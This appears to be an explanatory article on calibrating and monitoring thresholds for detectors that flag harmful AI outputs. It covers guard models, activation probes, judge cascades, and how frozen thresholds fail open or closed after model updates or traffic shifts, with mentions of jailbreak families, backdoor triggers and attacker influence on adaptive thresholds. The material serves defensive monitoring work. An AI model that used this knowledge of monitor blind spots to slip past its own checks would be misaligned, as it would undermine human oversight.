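# Threshold calibration and operating-point monitoring for detectors of harmful AI outputs

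## How a detector turns scores into alarms

A detector of harmful AI outputs is a classifier that runs alongside a language model and looks for material the operator does not want the model to produce, such as instructions for making a weapon or help with breaking into a network. It gives each item it examines a score, and a higher score means the item is more likely to be harmful. The operator picks a threshold, and the detector raises an alarm when a score rises above it. Depending on the system, an alarm can stop the reply, pass the item to a slower and more accurate detector, or send it to a human reviewer.

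Threshold calibration means choosing the threshold so that a stated share of harmless items, say 1%, sets off the alarm. Operating-point monitoring means measuring, while the detector is in service, what share of harmless items it flags and what share of harmful items it catches. A calibrated threshold needs monitoring because it suits one scorer and one stream of traffic. When developers replace their models or users change what they ask for, the same threshold can produce quite different rates. Much of the research on this consists of preprints from 2026, most of which scored users' prompts or the model's internal states while it processed them. Far fewer scored the model's replies.

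### What the common detectors score, and when

A guard model is a language model trained to classify text. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an early one from Meta. Its input is a list of unsafe categories, the conversation, and an instruction to assess either the user's message or the assistant's reply. Its output begins with the word "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of that word is the score. A guard model needs only text, so an operator can move it from one chatbot to another.

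Early guard models of this kind assessed a reply only once it was complete. Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one version that works this way and another that scores each token (one of the word fragments a language model writes in) as it appears. In the streaming detectors that *NExT-Guard* (2026) uses for comparison, a reply counts as unsafe if the detector triggers at any time, so the reply's effective score is roughly the highest it reaches during generation. Longer replies therefore have more chances to trigger the alarm. If a detector checked each harmless reply twenty times, and each check had an independent 0.1% chance of triggering, almost 2% of harmless replies would set off the alarm. Checks on neighbouring tokens are far from independent, so the true figure would be lower, but an operator who wants a given alarm rate per reply still has to set the threshold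 using scores for whole replies.

An activation probe is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum, that takes as input the language model's internal states, which are the numbers the model computes for each token. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes at Google DeepMind to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Their probes use the states from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash as it processes a prompt, and a score above the threshold can trigger a mitigation before the model answers. Because the model computes those states anyway, a probe adds very little computation. Unlike a text-based guard, however, a probe depends on the internal geometry of one particular version of the model, as Duan (2026) points out in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*.

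Kramár and colleagues scored only prompts, but *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that scores generated text. A probe screens every exchange as the model writes. The exchanges it flags go to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier.

The remaining common design uses a general-purpose language model as a judge, which receives a written instruction together with the item and returns a verdict. In the version that Kramár and colleagues tested, the verdict was a plain decision with no threshold behind it, so an operator with too many false alarms must rewrite the instruction. A judge can also produce a number, to which a threshold can be applied. To grade replies that testers had extracted from protected models, Cunningham and colleagues had language models count how many criteria of a rubric each finished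 reply met, and they called a reply harmful when its count reached half that of an unprotected model.

Judges are expensive, so operators combine them with cheaper detectors. In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues built, the cheaper detector is a probe with two thresholds on its score. Items at or below the lower threshold pass, items at or above the upper one raise an alarm, and the judge decides the rest. About 8% of items went to the judge, and the combination made fewer errors than either the probe or the judge alone, although the error bars were wide.

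### Thresholds, error rates and ranking

Suppose a detector has scored fifteen replies, ten of them benign and five harmful. The scores below are invented.

| | Scores | Above 0.75 | Above 0.55 | Above 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 benign | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60, 0.80 | 1 (FPR 10%) | 2 (FPR 20%) | 4 (FPR 40%) |
| 5 harmful | 0.45, 0.65, 0.70, 0.85, 0.95 | 2 (TPR 40%) | 4 (TPR 80%) | 5 (TPR 100%) |

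The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign items that the detector flags, and the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful items that it flags. The detector's operating point is its FPR and TPR at the deployed threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, the FPR is 10% and the TPR is 40%. Lowering the threshold to 0.55 raises the FPR to 20% and the TPR to 80%. Lowering it again to 0.35 catches the last harmful reply but also flags two more benign ones.

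AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the usual summary of a detector's quality, is the probability that a random harmful item scores above a random benign one. The five harmful and ten benign replies in the table form 50 harmful-benign pairs. The harmful reply at 0.45 outscores seven of the benign ones, those at 0.65 and 0.70 outscore nine each, and the top two outscore all ten. The harmful reply therefore scores higher in 45 of the 50 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.90. This calculation doesn't use a threshold, so changing the threshold doesn't affect the AUROC.

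A detector can therefore have a high AUROC and still catch almost nothing at the threshold the operator has set. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested detectors that score prompts from a model's internal signals against twelve families of jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's safety training). On the model Llama-2, one detector reached an AUROC of 0.942 against a family that appends an adversarial suffix to the request. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of benign prompts, it caught 11.4% of those attacks. The rest scored just below the threshold, so lowering it enough to raise the realised FPR from 5.4% to 7.6% raised the TPR from 11.4% to 100%. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports a milder form of the same pattern among detectors of prompt injection. Several models separated benign from adversarial prompts reasonably well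 overall but did poorly at strict, low-FPR thresholds.

Both error rates also depend on which items one counts, so an FPR quoted without its population is not very informative. The classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an earlier Anthropic system, had an FPR of 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a general exam-style benchmark, and 26.05% on chemistry questions from GPQA, a much harder one. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), each monitor had a threshold that flagged 1% of 10,000 opening messages from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The same thresholds flagged 2.0 to 3.6% of a second benign set, at least twice the rate on WildChat.

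Another weakness of the TPR is that someone must first decide which items are harmful. Tehabsim and colleagues hand-checked 40 replies that an automated procedure had labelled harmful, and only 3 met their stricter standard of actionable harm. The best threshold also varies with the policy. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", which an operator can count as safe or unsafe, so it works like a threshold with two settings. For the largest model, counting it as safe raised the F1 score (which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful items caught) from 68.9 to 82.8 on prompts from the ToxicChat benchmark, but lowered it from 91.4 to 76.0 on prompts from the Aegis benchmark.

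### Alarm volume when harm is rare

Prevalence is the share of traffic that is harmful, and in most services it is small. If prevalence is 0.1%, a service that handles 1 million items a day gets 1,000 harmful items and 999,000 benign ones. A detector with a TPR of 70% catches 700 of the harmful items and misses 300. The FPR then almost entirely determines how useful its alarms are.

| FPR | Correct alarms | False alarms | All alarms per day | Share correct |
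|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 700 | 9,990 | 10,690 | 6.5% |
| 0.1% | 700 | 999 | 1,699 | 41.2% |

When benign items outnumber harmful ones 999 to 1, more than nine in ten alarms are false at a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%. Work on deployed detectors therefore concentrates on FPRs of 1% and below.

The table makes the stricter setting look better than it would be in practice, because a single detector usually cannot cut its FPR tenfold and keep the same TPR. In tests by Tehabsim and colleagues, a linear probe on Llama-3 caught 68% of attacks, averaged over the twelve families, at a nominal FPR of 5%, and 42% at 1%. On easier problems, a detector can combine a low FPR with a high TPR. In *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026), a detector tested on a public set of credit-card transactions, 0.17% of them fraudulent, caught 83% of the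 fraud at an FPR of 0.1%. On the 139,556 held-out transactions, that comes to about 200 frauds caught and 140 false alarms, so nearly 60% of the alarms would be correct. The card-fraud example is useful for checking the arithmetic, but it doesn't show how well detectors can identify harmful text.

An operator rarely sees the FPR directly in service. The logs show the flag rate, which is the share of all traffic, benign and harmful, that the detector flags. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system on production traffic and report a flag rate of 0.05%, against 0.38% for its predecessor. At a million items a day, that would be 500 alarms instead of 3,800. When nearly all traffic is benign, a flag rate of 0.05% means the FPR cannot be much above 0.05%. The flag rate gives no information about the TPR.

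### Threshold calibration and probability calibration

Calibration also has an older meaning in machine learning. A classifier's probabilities are calibrated if, for example, 80% of the items it scores at 0.8 are harmful. Threshold calibration instead sets the threshold so that a chosen share of benign items scores above it, and the scores can be on any scale. For one comparison, Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds so that each system refused 0.1% of WildChat, which they could do without knowing what probability of harm a given score represented.

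The difference in what each needs to know shows up in Bayes' rule. Write π for the prevalence, h(s) for how common the score s is among harmful items, and b(s) for how common it is among benign ones. Then

P(harmful | s) = π·h(s) / (π·h(s) + (1 − π)·b(s)).

The FPR depends only on b, because it is the fraction of benign scores above the threshold. An operator can estimate it by scoring many benign items and counting how many exceed the threshold. A calibrated probability also depends on h and π. Attackers change h whenever they find a new method, and π changes with the news, the user base and the number of attackers that week. Berlin gives this as the main argument for calibrating only on benign items, because new attacks are hard to list and label, while benign traffic is plentiful and comparatively stable.

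The chance that a high-scoring item is harmful depends heavily on the prevalence π. Suppose a score of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated on a benchmark where half the items are harmful, so the score is nine times as common among harmful items as among benign ones. In traffic where 0.1% of items are harmful, an item with that score has a 0.9% chance of being harmful. Prevalence also affects the share of alarms that are correct. In the earlier example, if prevalence falls from 0.1% to 0.01% while the detector keeps its TPR of 70% and its FPR of 0.1%, that share drops from 41% to 6.5%.

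Guard models were poorly calibrated even on fixed benchmarks. In an October 2024 preprint, *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues tested nine guard models on twelve benchmarks of prompts and replies. They took the probabilities of the label words, such as "safe" and "unsafe", as the model's confidence. To calculate the expected calibration error, they sorted the predictions into bins by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size. If a model is 95% confident about the items in a bin but right about only 75% of them, the gap is 20 points. The lowest average error was 14.4% for prompts and 11.4% for replies, and most models were overconfident. One model, WildGuard, classified jailbreak prompts well, with an F1 score of 92.8%, but had a calibration error of 34.9%.

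The standard fix, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw outputs by a constant fitted on labelled examples. On replies, it lowered the average error of the original Llama Guard from 22.7% to 19.4% but raised that of another model, MD-Judge, from 11.4% to 14.5%. *ProbGuard* (2026), a later attempt, samples possible continuations of an unfinished reply to estimate the probability that it will turn out unsafe. Its main result, an attack success rate of at most 1% on six kinds of jailbreak, measures blocking and does not show whether its probabilities would be accurate at the rate of unsafe replies in real traffic.

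Better-calibrated probabilities would not fix a detector that misses attacks at a low FPR. Temperature scaling of a two-way classifier keeps the items in the same order, so the top-scoring 1% of benign items stay the same, and so do the harmful items above them. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* attributes its detectors' poor results at strict thresholds largely to calibration, but acknowledges that it ran no dedicated calibration study. That explanation can hold where someone carried over a fixed cut-off such as 0.5. If the threshold is chosen afresh for each FPR, the cause is how the benign and harmful scores overlap at the top of the range. Calibrated probabilities are still useful for tasks such as weighing the harm of a miss against the harm of a false alarm.

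### When the threshold no longer fits

A frozen threshold is one that the operator keeps after the scorer, the monitored model or the traffic has changed. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds for a linear probe to flag 1% of benign prompts, then replaced the underlying language model. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the FPR rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC moved by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18. For the service with a million items a day, that would raise daily false alarms from about 10,000 to 151,000. Shire and Kim call this failing closed. A detector that fails open flags far fewer benign items than intended, so it is more permissive than its operator believes.

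Researchers disagree on how operators should respond to such drift. Berlin recalibrates at every release, before the new scorer goes live, so that a given alarm level always corresponds to the same FPR. Duan keeps the threshold and corrects the scores, by mapping the updated model's internal states back towards those on which the probe was trained. Shire and Kim measure the FPR at the deployed threshold on stored benign prompts and recompute the threshold if the rate has changed. A fourth approach adjusts the threshold continuously based on live traffic. The operator then doesn't have to notice a change, but anyone who sends traffic, including an attacker, gains some control over the threshold.

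## Why a threshold goes stale when scores drift

Score drift is a change in the distribution of scores, whether it comes from the scorer, the monitored model or the traffic. It can change both error rates at a fixed threshold even if the detector is no worse at telling harmful items from benign ones.

### What moves the scores

The most obvious cause of drift is a new version of the detector. Retraining a guard model changes the scores it gives to the same items, and Berlin's argument for recalibrating at each release starts from that fact. An activation probe's scores can drift even when the probe is unchanged, because updating the language model changes the probe's inputs.

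Fine-tuning also shifts scores, though on a smaller scale. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), which studies models fine-tuned on a few examples, distinguishes the order of a probe's scores from their location. AUROC depends only on the order, while accuracy at a fixed threshold also depends on the location.

Operators also compress models to make them cheaper to run. Quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits, introduces rounding errors into the internal states, but these may not move scores much. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) measures how strongly a model's internal states separate harmful prompts, and one model scored 1.32 at both 16-bit and 4-bit precision. This measure describes the whole model, though, so individual prompts could still have crossed a threshold. Pruning, which removes weights altogether,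 can noticeably change how many prompts are flagged. Shire and Kim cite an anonymous 2026 submission, *Frozen input-harm probes under compression*, in which a probe with a fixed threshold flagged fewer prompts after pruning had zeroed two of every four weights.

Changing the hardware seems harmless by comparison. When Shire and Kim ran the same Mistral model on two types of GPU, the internal states differed at 16 of the 17 layers they examined, but the false positive rate changed by less than 0.3% of its value.

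Scores can also shift when the text around a user's message changes. A chat template wraps each message in markers that show who is speaking, and many services put a system prompt (a standing instruction from the operator) in front of it. A model's internal state at each token depends on everything before that token, so a new system prompt changes a probe's input even when the user types the same words. For a guard model such as Llama Guard, an edit to its list of unsafe categories can change every score. Shire and Kim left successive Llama Guard releases out of their main comparisons because that list had changed between releases.

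Scores can also drift because the traffic changes, even if the scorer doesn't. When a chatbot opens to programmers or to speakers of another language, it starts to receive harmless items that score differently from the ones the operator used to set the threshold.

### Why AUROC does not register a uniform shift

The simplest kind of drift adds the same amount, c, to every score. Write H for the score of a random harmful item, B for the score of a random benign one, and T for the threshold. AUROC is then P(H > B), and

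P(H + c > B + c) = P(H > B),

so AUROC stays the same. The FPR does not:

P(B + c > T) = P(B > T − c).

Raising every score by c has the same effect as lowering the threshold by c. If every score in the earlier table of fifteen replies rose by 0.20, a threshold of 0.75 would flag the same replies that a threshold of 0.55 flags with the original scores, and both error rates would double. The detector would rank the replies as well as before, but its operating point would no longer be the one that was chosen.

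To see how much drift can change the error rates, suppose benign scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and harmful scores follow N(3,1). The AUROC is 0.983. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of benign items and 75% of harmful ones, and a threshold of 1.64 flags 5% and 91%. The table shows the error rates after an update changes every score and the operator keeps the old threshold. AUROC is 0.983 in every row.

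| Change to every score | FPR, 1% target | TPR, 1% target | FPR, 5% target | TPR, 5% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 75% | 5.0% | 91% |
| Add 0.5 | 3.4% | 88% | 12.6% | 97% |
| Subtract 0.5 | 0.24% | 57% | 1.6% | 80% |
| Multiply by 1.2 | 2.6% | 86% | 8.5% | 95% |
| Multiply by 1.2, then add 0.5 | 6.4% | 93% | 17.0% | 98% |
| Multiply by 1.2, then subtract 0.5 | 0.93% | 74% | 3.7% | 89% |

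The example service handles a million items a day, 1,000 of them harmful, and targets a 1% false-alarm rate. After the upward shift, false alarms rise from about 10,000 a day to 34,000, and the reviewers will notice. After the downward shift, the number of harmful items caught falls from 750 to about 570, but false alarms also fall to about 2,400, so the update looks like an improvement to anyone who watches only the alarm queue.

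The same shift in benign scores multiplies a low FPR by more than a high one. Adding 0.5 to the scores multiplies the FPR by 3.4 at the 1% target but by 2.5 at the 5% target. At a 0.1% target, which needs a threshold of 3.09, it would multiply the FPR by 4.8. This happens because the tail of the normal curve thins out faster further from the mean, so the same shift pushes proportionally more items over a higher threshold. If the tail fell off exponentially instead, a given shift would multiply the FPR by the same factor at every target. In absolute terms, the 5% threshold gains more false alarms, an extra 7.6% of benign items compared with 2.4% at the 1% threshold.

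Multiplying every score by 1.2 spreads the scores out but leaves AUROC unchanged, because the items stay in the same order. The wider spread can make a shift worse or hide it. In the table's last row, it almost exactly offsets the downward shift at the 1% target, where the FPR is 0.93%, but at the 5% target the FPR is 3.7%. An operator who checked only the 1% threshold would conclude that nothing had changed.

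Some updates also push harmful and benign scores closer together. This lowers AUROC, and a new threshold can only partly repair the damage. Shire and Kim describe a test by Varshney (2026) on constructed scores, in which refitting the threshold recovered most of the accuracy lost to a uniform shift but less than half of the accuracy lost to a weaker signal.

### Public model updates under a frozen threshold

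The worked example assumes convenient distributions and a convenient shift. To test real updates, Shire and Kim collected 16 pairs of publicly released models, each an earlier and a later version with the same architecture size, and ran 18 comparisons (two pairs appear twice, with different prompts). In each comparison, they trained a linear probe on 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful, using the earlier model's internal states averaged over the tokens of the prompt. They set the threshold so that at most 1% of a separate set of benign prompts reached it. Then they ran the same prompts through the later model, without changing the probe or the threshold, and counted the flags. The probes scored only prompts, and the models generated no replies.

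At a 1% target false positive rate (FPR), very few prompts determine the threshold. With 1,000 benign prompts, it sits near the tenth-highest score. Shire and Kim therefore split their benign prompts 1,000 times into one set for choosing the threshold and another for testing it, and averaged the results. They call it failing closed when the FPR at least doubles, and failing open when it falls by at least half.

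By that rule, 10 of the 18 thresholds failed closed, 1 failed open, and 7 stayed within a factor of two. The table shows seven of the comparisons. A "base" model has only learned to continue text, and an "instruct" model has had further training to follow instructions. Aegis and WildGuardMix are collections of safety-related prompts.

| Update and prompts | FPR after ÷ before, 1% target | FPR after ÷ before, 5% target | TPR at 1% target | AUROC |
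|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct (Aegis) | 17.4 | 5.2 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct (Aegis) | 6.8 | 3.0 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B base to Llama-3.1-8B base (Aegis) | 3.2 | 1.8 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both instruct (WildGuardMix) | 2.3 | 1.6 | 77.3% → 83.9% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct (Aegis) | 1.6 | 1.2 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
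| OLMo-2-7B, second post-training step (WildGuardMix) | 1.05 | 1.01 | 82.9% → 83.7% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 (WildGuardMix) | 0.055 | 0.11 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The first row is the case where the FPR rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The ratio of 17.4 is an average over the 1,000 redivisions, so it differs from 15.12 divided by 1.01.) The probe also caught twice as many harmful prompts. The TPR rose in all ten comparisons that failed closed, as it does when every score moves up. An operator could have gotten those extra detections at any time by lowering the threshold, but had presumably decided they were not worth the false alarms.

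The last row is more worrying because the update halved the probe's detection of harmful prompts while AUROC fell by only 0.004. In the service with a million items a day, false alarms would drop from about 10,000 to about 550, and harmful items caught from 738 to 365. Unlike some of the other updates, this one didn't change the text format, but it did change two configuration settings that affect how the model handles position and distance in a text. This is a single case, and Shire and Kim warn against concluding from it that updates fail open either often or rarely.

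Duan's proposed staleness criteria, a fall in AUROC of 0.05 or a value below 0.70, would have raised no alarm in any of the 18 comparisons, because AUROC hardly moved. The small change in version number was no better a guide. The FPR tripled between Llama-3 and Llama-3.1, even though a standard measure of similarity between the two base models' internal states never fell below 0.993 out of 1 at any layer.

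The problem does not seem to be limited to linear probes. When Shire and Kim replaced them with small neural networks on the first nine comparisons, seven of the thresholds failed closed, compared with eight for the linear probes. The size of the problem does depend on which benign prompts are counted. XSTest includes 250 harmless prompts worded to sound dangerous. At one middle layer, the update in the table's first row raised the share of these prompts that the probe flagged from 5.3% to 48.0%. When Phi-3.5-mini replaced Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, the FPR on WildGuardMix rose by only 17%, but the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that the probe flagged more than doubled. So a threshold that still works for ordinary traffic can fail users whose harmless questions score close to it.

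The count of ten failures is tentative because Shire and Kim chose the factor of two after they had seen some of the scores, and because the range over the redivisions includes 2 in four of the ten comparisons. At a 5% target, five thresholds failed closed and one failed open. In all eleven comparisons that had failed at 1%, the proportional change was smaller at 5%, as expected from the normal curve.

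A looser target can still be unsafe. Shire and Kim also tested whether the updated model missed the target by more than the old model did, since the old model's own miss depends on which prompts happened to be used to set the threshold. By this second test, two of the seven updates they measured on Aegis caused damage at a 1% target, and six did at 5%. The estimate is steadier at 5% because more prompts lie above the threshold, but this does not fully explain the difference, and Shire and Kim say they do not know the reason.

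### How much shift and spread explain

If updates mainly slide and stretch the scores, as in the worked example, then the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores should be enough to account for the new FPR. Shire and Kim tested this with what they call a two-moment model. Let μ₀ and σ₀ be the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ the same quantities after it. The model replaces each old score by

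new score = μ₁ + (old score − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

and counts how many of the replaced scores reach the threshold. It keeps the shape of the old distribution, so it does not assume a bell curve. This is useful, because in eight of the nine comparisons that Shire and Kim checked, the benign scores had a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution has.

They first fitted the model, which shifts and stretches the scores, to 156 combinations of update and layer. The model's ratio of new to old FPR was within a factor of 1.5 of the measured ratio in 88.5% of them. However, the FPR hardly changed in many combinations, and a model that predicted no change would have done well on those. Among the 120 combinations where the FPR changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the model was equally close in 85.8%, compared with 26.7% for a simpler version that shifted the scores without stretching them.

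For a second set of nine updates, they recorded their predictions in their own repository before they had any test scores. The model's predictions were within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 combinations, compared with 73.0% for the shift-only version. Only 22 of the 63 combinations had moved much, and for those the figures were 77.3% and 40.9%. The second set therefore supports the model, but less strongly than the 90.5% suggests.

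Changes in the spread of scores clearly matter for these probes. *Rankings survive, scales drift*, another anonymous 2026 submission, examined probes that predict a vision-language model's mistakes. According to Shire and Kim's summary, it found instead that further training mostly shifted the scores by a constant. The two studies used different probes for different purposes, so both findings can be right.

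The two-moment model takes μ₁ and σ₁ from the same prompts whose FPR it then calculates, so it can explain a change that has already happened but cannot forecast the next one. It also did worse when Shire and Kim shifted the scores artificially, with predictions within a factor of 1.5 in 65.6% of cases. Every miss involved a downward shift, which makes a detector more permissive, so the model alone is not enough to check for that problem.

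A probe refitted on the updated model separates harmful from benign prompts about as well as the old probe did. So for most of these updates, the model's internal states still contain the information needed to tell them apart, and the old threshold is in the wrong place. Larger changes can also make the ranking of harmful prompts above benign ones less accurate.

### Which updates do the most damage

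Eight of the first nine comparisons failed closed, and most of those updates turned a base model into an instruct model. In the second nine, where nearly all the updates started from a model that already followed instructions, only three thresholds failed in either direction. This difference might suggest that the first round of instruction training causes most threshold failures and that later updates are fairly safe.

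Shire and Kim do not draw that conclusion, because any of several other differences between the two sets could have contributed. In the first set, they gave both models the raw prompt without the chat template that an instruct model normally receives. In the second, they used each instruct model's own template and averaged the internal states over the user's message only. They also chose the second set by a rule they had written down in advance, but recorded no rule for choosing the first.

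Other work suggests the same, however. *The base case* (2026), an anonymous submission to the reviewing service ACL Rolling Review, carried probes between the successive training stages of two open models, OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B, and on to fine-tuned versions of the final stage. According to Shire and Kim, the probes' rankings held up, but a threshold set for a 5% FPR at the original stage drifted from that rate. Updates to a model that had already been through post-training caused less drift than updates to the base model. Another anonymous submission that they cite, *Fighting the drift* (2026), measured how far a carried-over probe fell short of one refitted at each stage, and found most of the gap after supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns from example answers. This gap is a different quantity from the FPR at a frozen threshold, but the result points to the same stage.

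The figures from the second set are also consistent with this. Going from the OLMo-2 base model to its supervised version multiplied the FPR by 5.9, while four later training steps in OLMo-2 and another open model, Tulu-3, multiplied it by between 0.78 and 1.06. The risk therefore seems greatest when a detector trained on a base model is used on the finished chatbot. Operators who only replace one chat model with another face a smaller risk on average, but the one threshold that failed open did so after such a replacement.

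In the OLMo-2 comparison, the base model received raw text and its successor received a chat template, so the effect of the new weights is hard to separate from the effect of the new input format. The default system prompt changed in two other comparisons. The FPR rose by a factor of 2.3 from Llama-3 to Llama-3.1, which adds a block of system text, but barely changed from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, which has different system text.

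Shire and Kim repeated these three comparisons with probes that used the internal state at the last position of the formatted prompt, instead of an average over the user's message. With these probes, the Llama and Qwen thresholds failed open, and the OLMo-2 threshold stayed within a factor of two. The rerun also selected a new layer for each probe, so the change in position may not fully explain the reversal. Still, with the same pair of models and the same prompts, the direction of the failure depended on how the developer had built the probe, so nobody could have predicted it from the release notes.

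To control the update more tightly, Shire and Kim also fine-tuned the Mistral-7B v0.1 base model themselves. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the originals unchanged. They trained one version on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, and two others on the safety datasets HH-harmless and PKU-SafeRLHF. They trained each version for 25, 100 and 400 steps.

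Training on the safety data moved the FPR much further from its target than training on Alpaca did. After 25 steps, the FPR at the frozen threshold was off by a factor of about 1.6 for Alpaca and about 10 for PKU-SafeRLHF, averaged over the layers. At the worst layer, it was 1.6 times its target for Alpaca, 21 times for PKU-SafeRLHF and 34 times for HH-harmless. The FPR was furthest from its target at 25 steps for all three datasets, although Shire and Kim had predicted that more training would make the error larger.

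The probe's geometry may explain this. A linear probe's score is a weighted sum, so it responds only to movement along the one direction that its weights define. The Mistral model's internal states have 4,096 dimensions, and in that many dimensions most movements are almost perpendicular to any given direction. The cosine of the angle between a random movement and the probe's direction averages about 0.012 in absolute value, where 1 means parallel and 0 means perpendicular.

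After 25 steps on Alpaca, the average benign prompt had moved 28.9 units (standard deviations of the original states), but its cosine with the probe's direction was −0.001, so it had moved almost nothing along that direction. After 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, it had moved 51.2 units with a cosine of 0.041, or about 2.1 units towards the harmful side. This movement is still within a few degrees of perpendicular to the probe's direction, but it is long enough for the small angle to matter. Shire and Kim suggest that safety training moves benign prompts towards what the probe treats as harmful, though they present this as an interpretation, not a demonstrated cause.

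If this is right, the updates developers release to make a model safer are the ones most likely to disrupt a probe that monitors it. The evidence so far is thin, with only one training run per combination of dataset and step count, all on one model. The HH-harmless data also contained some of the prompts Shire and Kim used for testing, which leaves PKU-SafeRLHF as the clean comparison.

Shire and Kim tested only open-weight models with at most 9 billion parameters, so they did not measure the much larger models behind commercial chatbots. They also assume that an operator replaces the model but keeps the probe and threshold, and they do not claim that any particular company does this.

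### New users and new tasks

When the users change rather than the model, the scorer gives each item the same score as before, and only the mix of items changes. In the example with normal distributions, suppose a fifth of the benign traffic now comes from security students, whose harmless questions score 1 on average instead of 0. The threshold of 2.33 flags 9.2% of their questions, which raises the overall FPR from 1% to about 2.6%. Most of the false alarms are now on the students' questions. The TPR stays at 75% because the harmful items have not changed. AUROC does fall this time, but only from 0.983 to 0.971, and few people would infer from that drop that false alarms had more than doubled.

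Tehabsim and colleagues measured a gap of this kind between the prompts researchers often use to set thresholds and the prompts people actually type. They took 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of such prompts. They then applied the threshold to 500 benign prompts from ToxicChat, a set of real users' messages to a chatbot. Again, the detectors scored prompts, not replies.

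They mainly studied MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's internal states, layer by layer, with those of stored benign and malicious examples. On unseen Dolly prompts, its FPR on Llama-2 stayed close to 5%, but on ToxicChat it ranged from 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the language model. The table gives the FPR on ToxicChat for MTK and four other detectors, all with thresholds from Dolly. GradSafe uses the model's gradients, HiddenDetect uses its internal states, and windowed perplexity measures how improbable the wording is.

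| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

Nineteen of the twenty combinations have an FPR above the 5% target. A threshold set on only 200 prompts will miss its target somewhat by chance, but Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that chance alone would rarely push the FPR above about 9%. Sixteen of the twenty values exceed that.

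They also tested whether the small calibration set was to blame by setting MTK's threshold on equally small samples from ToxicChat. The FPR was lower than with the Dolly threshold, so the source of the prompts mattered more than their number. A larger Dolly sample would have made the threshold estimate more precise but would not have corrected it.

The immediate reason is that the detectors gave Dolly prompts lower scores than real users' messages. For MTK and the linear probe, this may be partly because the benign examples used to build them included Dolly prompts. But windowed perplexity uses no such examples and missed its target on all four models, so this cannot be the full explanation.

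Another possible objection is that some of the supposedly benign messages were really attacks, so flagging them was correct. Tehabsim and colleagues repeated the test on WildChat, where 19 of the 20 combinations again exceeded the target. Removing prompts with explicit signs of a jailbreak made little difference. Thresholds carried over better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, although neither transfer was exact.

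The wrong threshold also makes a detector look better than it is. With the Dolly threshold, MTK on Llama-2 caught 96.5% of attacks, averaged over the twelve families, but with a threshold from ToxicChat it caught 57.0%. Reporting the 96.5% next to a 5% FPR would overstate the detector's performance, because it reaches that FPR only on curated prompts.

Task types can have a similar effect on detectors that score a model's output during generation. The clearest example comes from work on backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a model and that a secret trigger sets off. *SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) detects them with a by-product of speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by having a small draft model propose the next few tokens and the large model accept or reject each one. The score for a reply is the share of checked tokens that the large model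 accepted. When a backdoor fires, the large model's output diverges from the draft model's predictions and acceptance drops, so a low score is suspicious.

Ordinary replies vary considerably in how predictable they are. Wen and colleagues found an average acceptance rate of about 0.83 for harmless mathematics problems and about 0.68 for harmless requests to summarise an article. The detector still separated triggered replies from clean ones on all four kinds of task, with an AUROC ranging from 0.874 for summaries to 1.000 for mathematics. But a threshold set tightly on mathematics would flag many harmless summaries, and one set on summaries would sit further below the normal range for mathematics. If a service's users switched from homework to summarising reports, its FPR could climb without any change to either model.

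The acceptance rate also depends on the draft model. In one experiment, the average rate for clean replies was about 0.66 with one draft model and about 0.75 with another that had deliberately been given the same backdoor as the large model. Operators choose a draft model for speed and may not think of replacing it as a change to a safety system.

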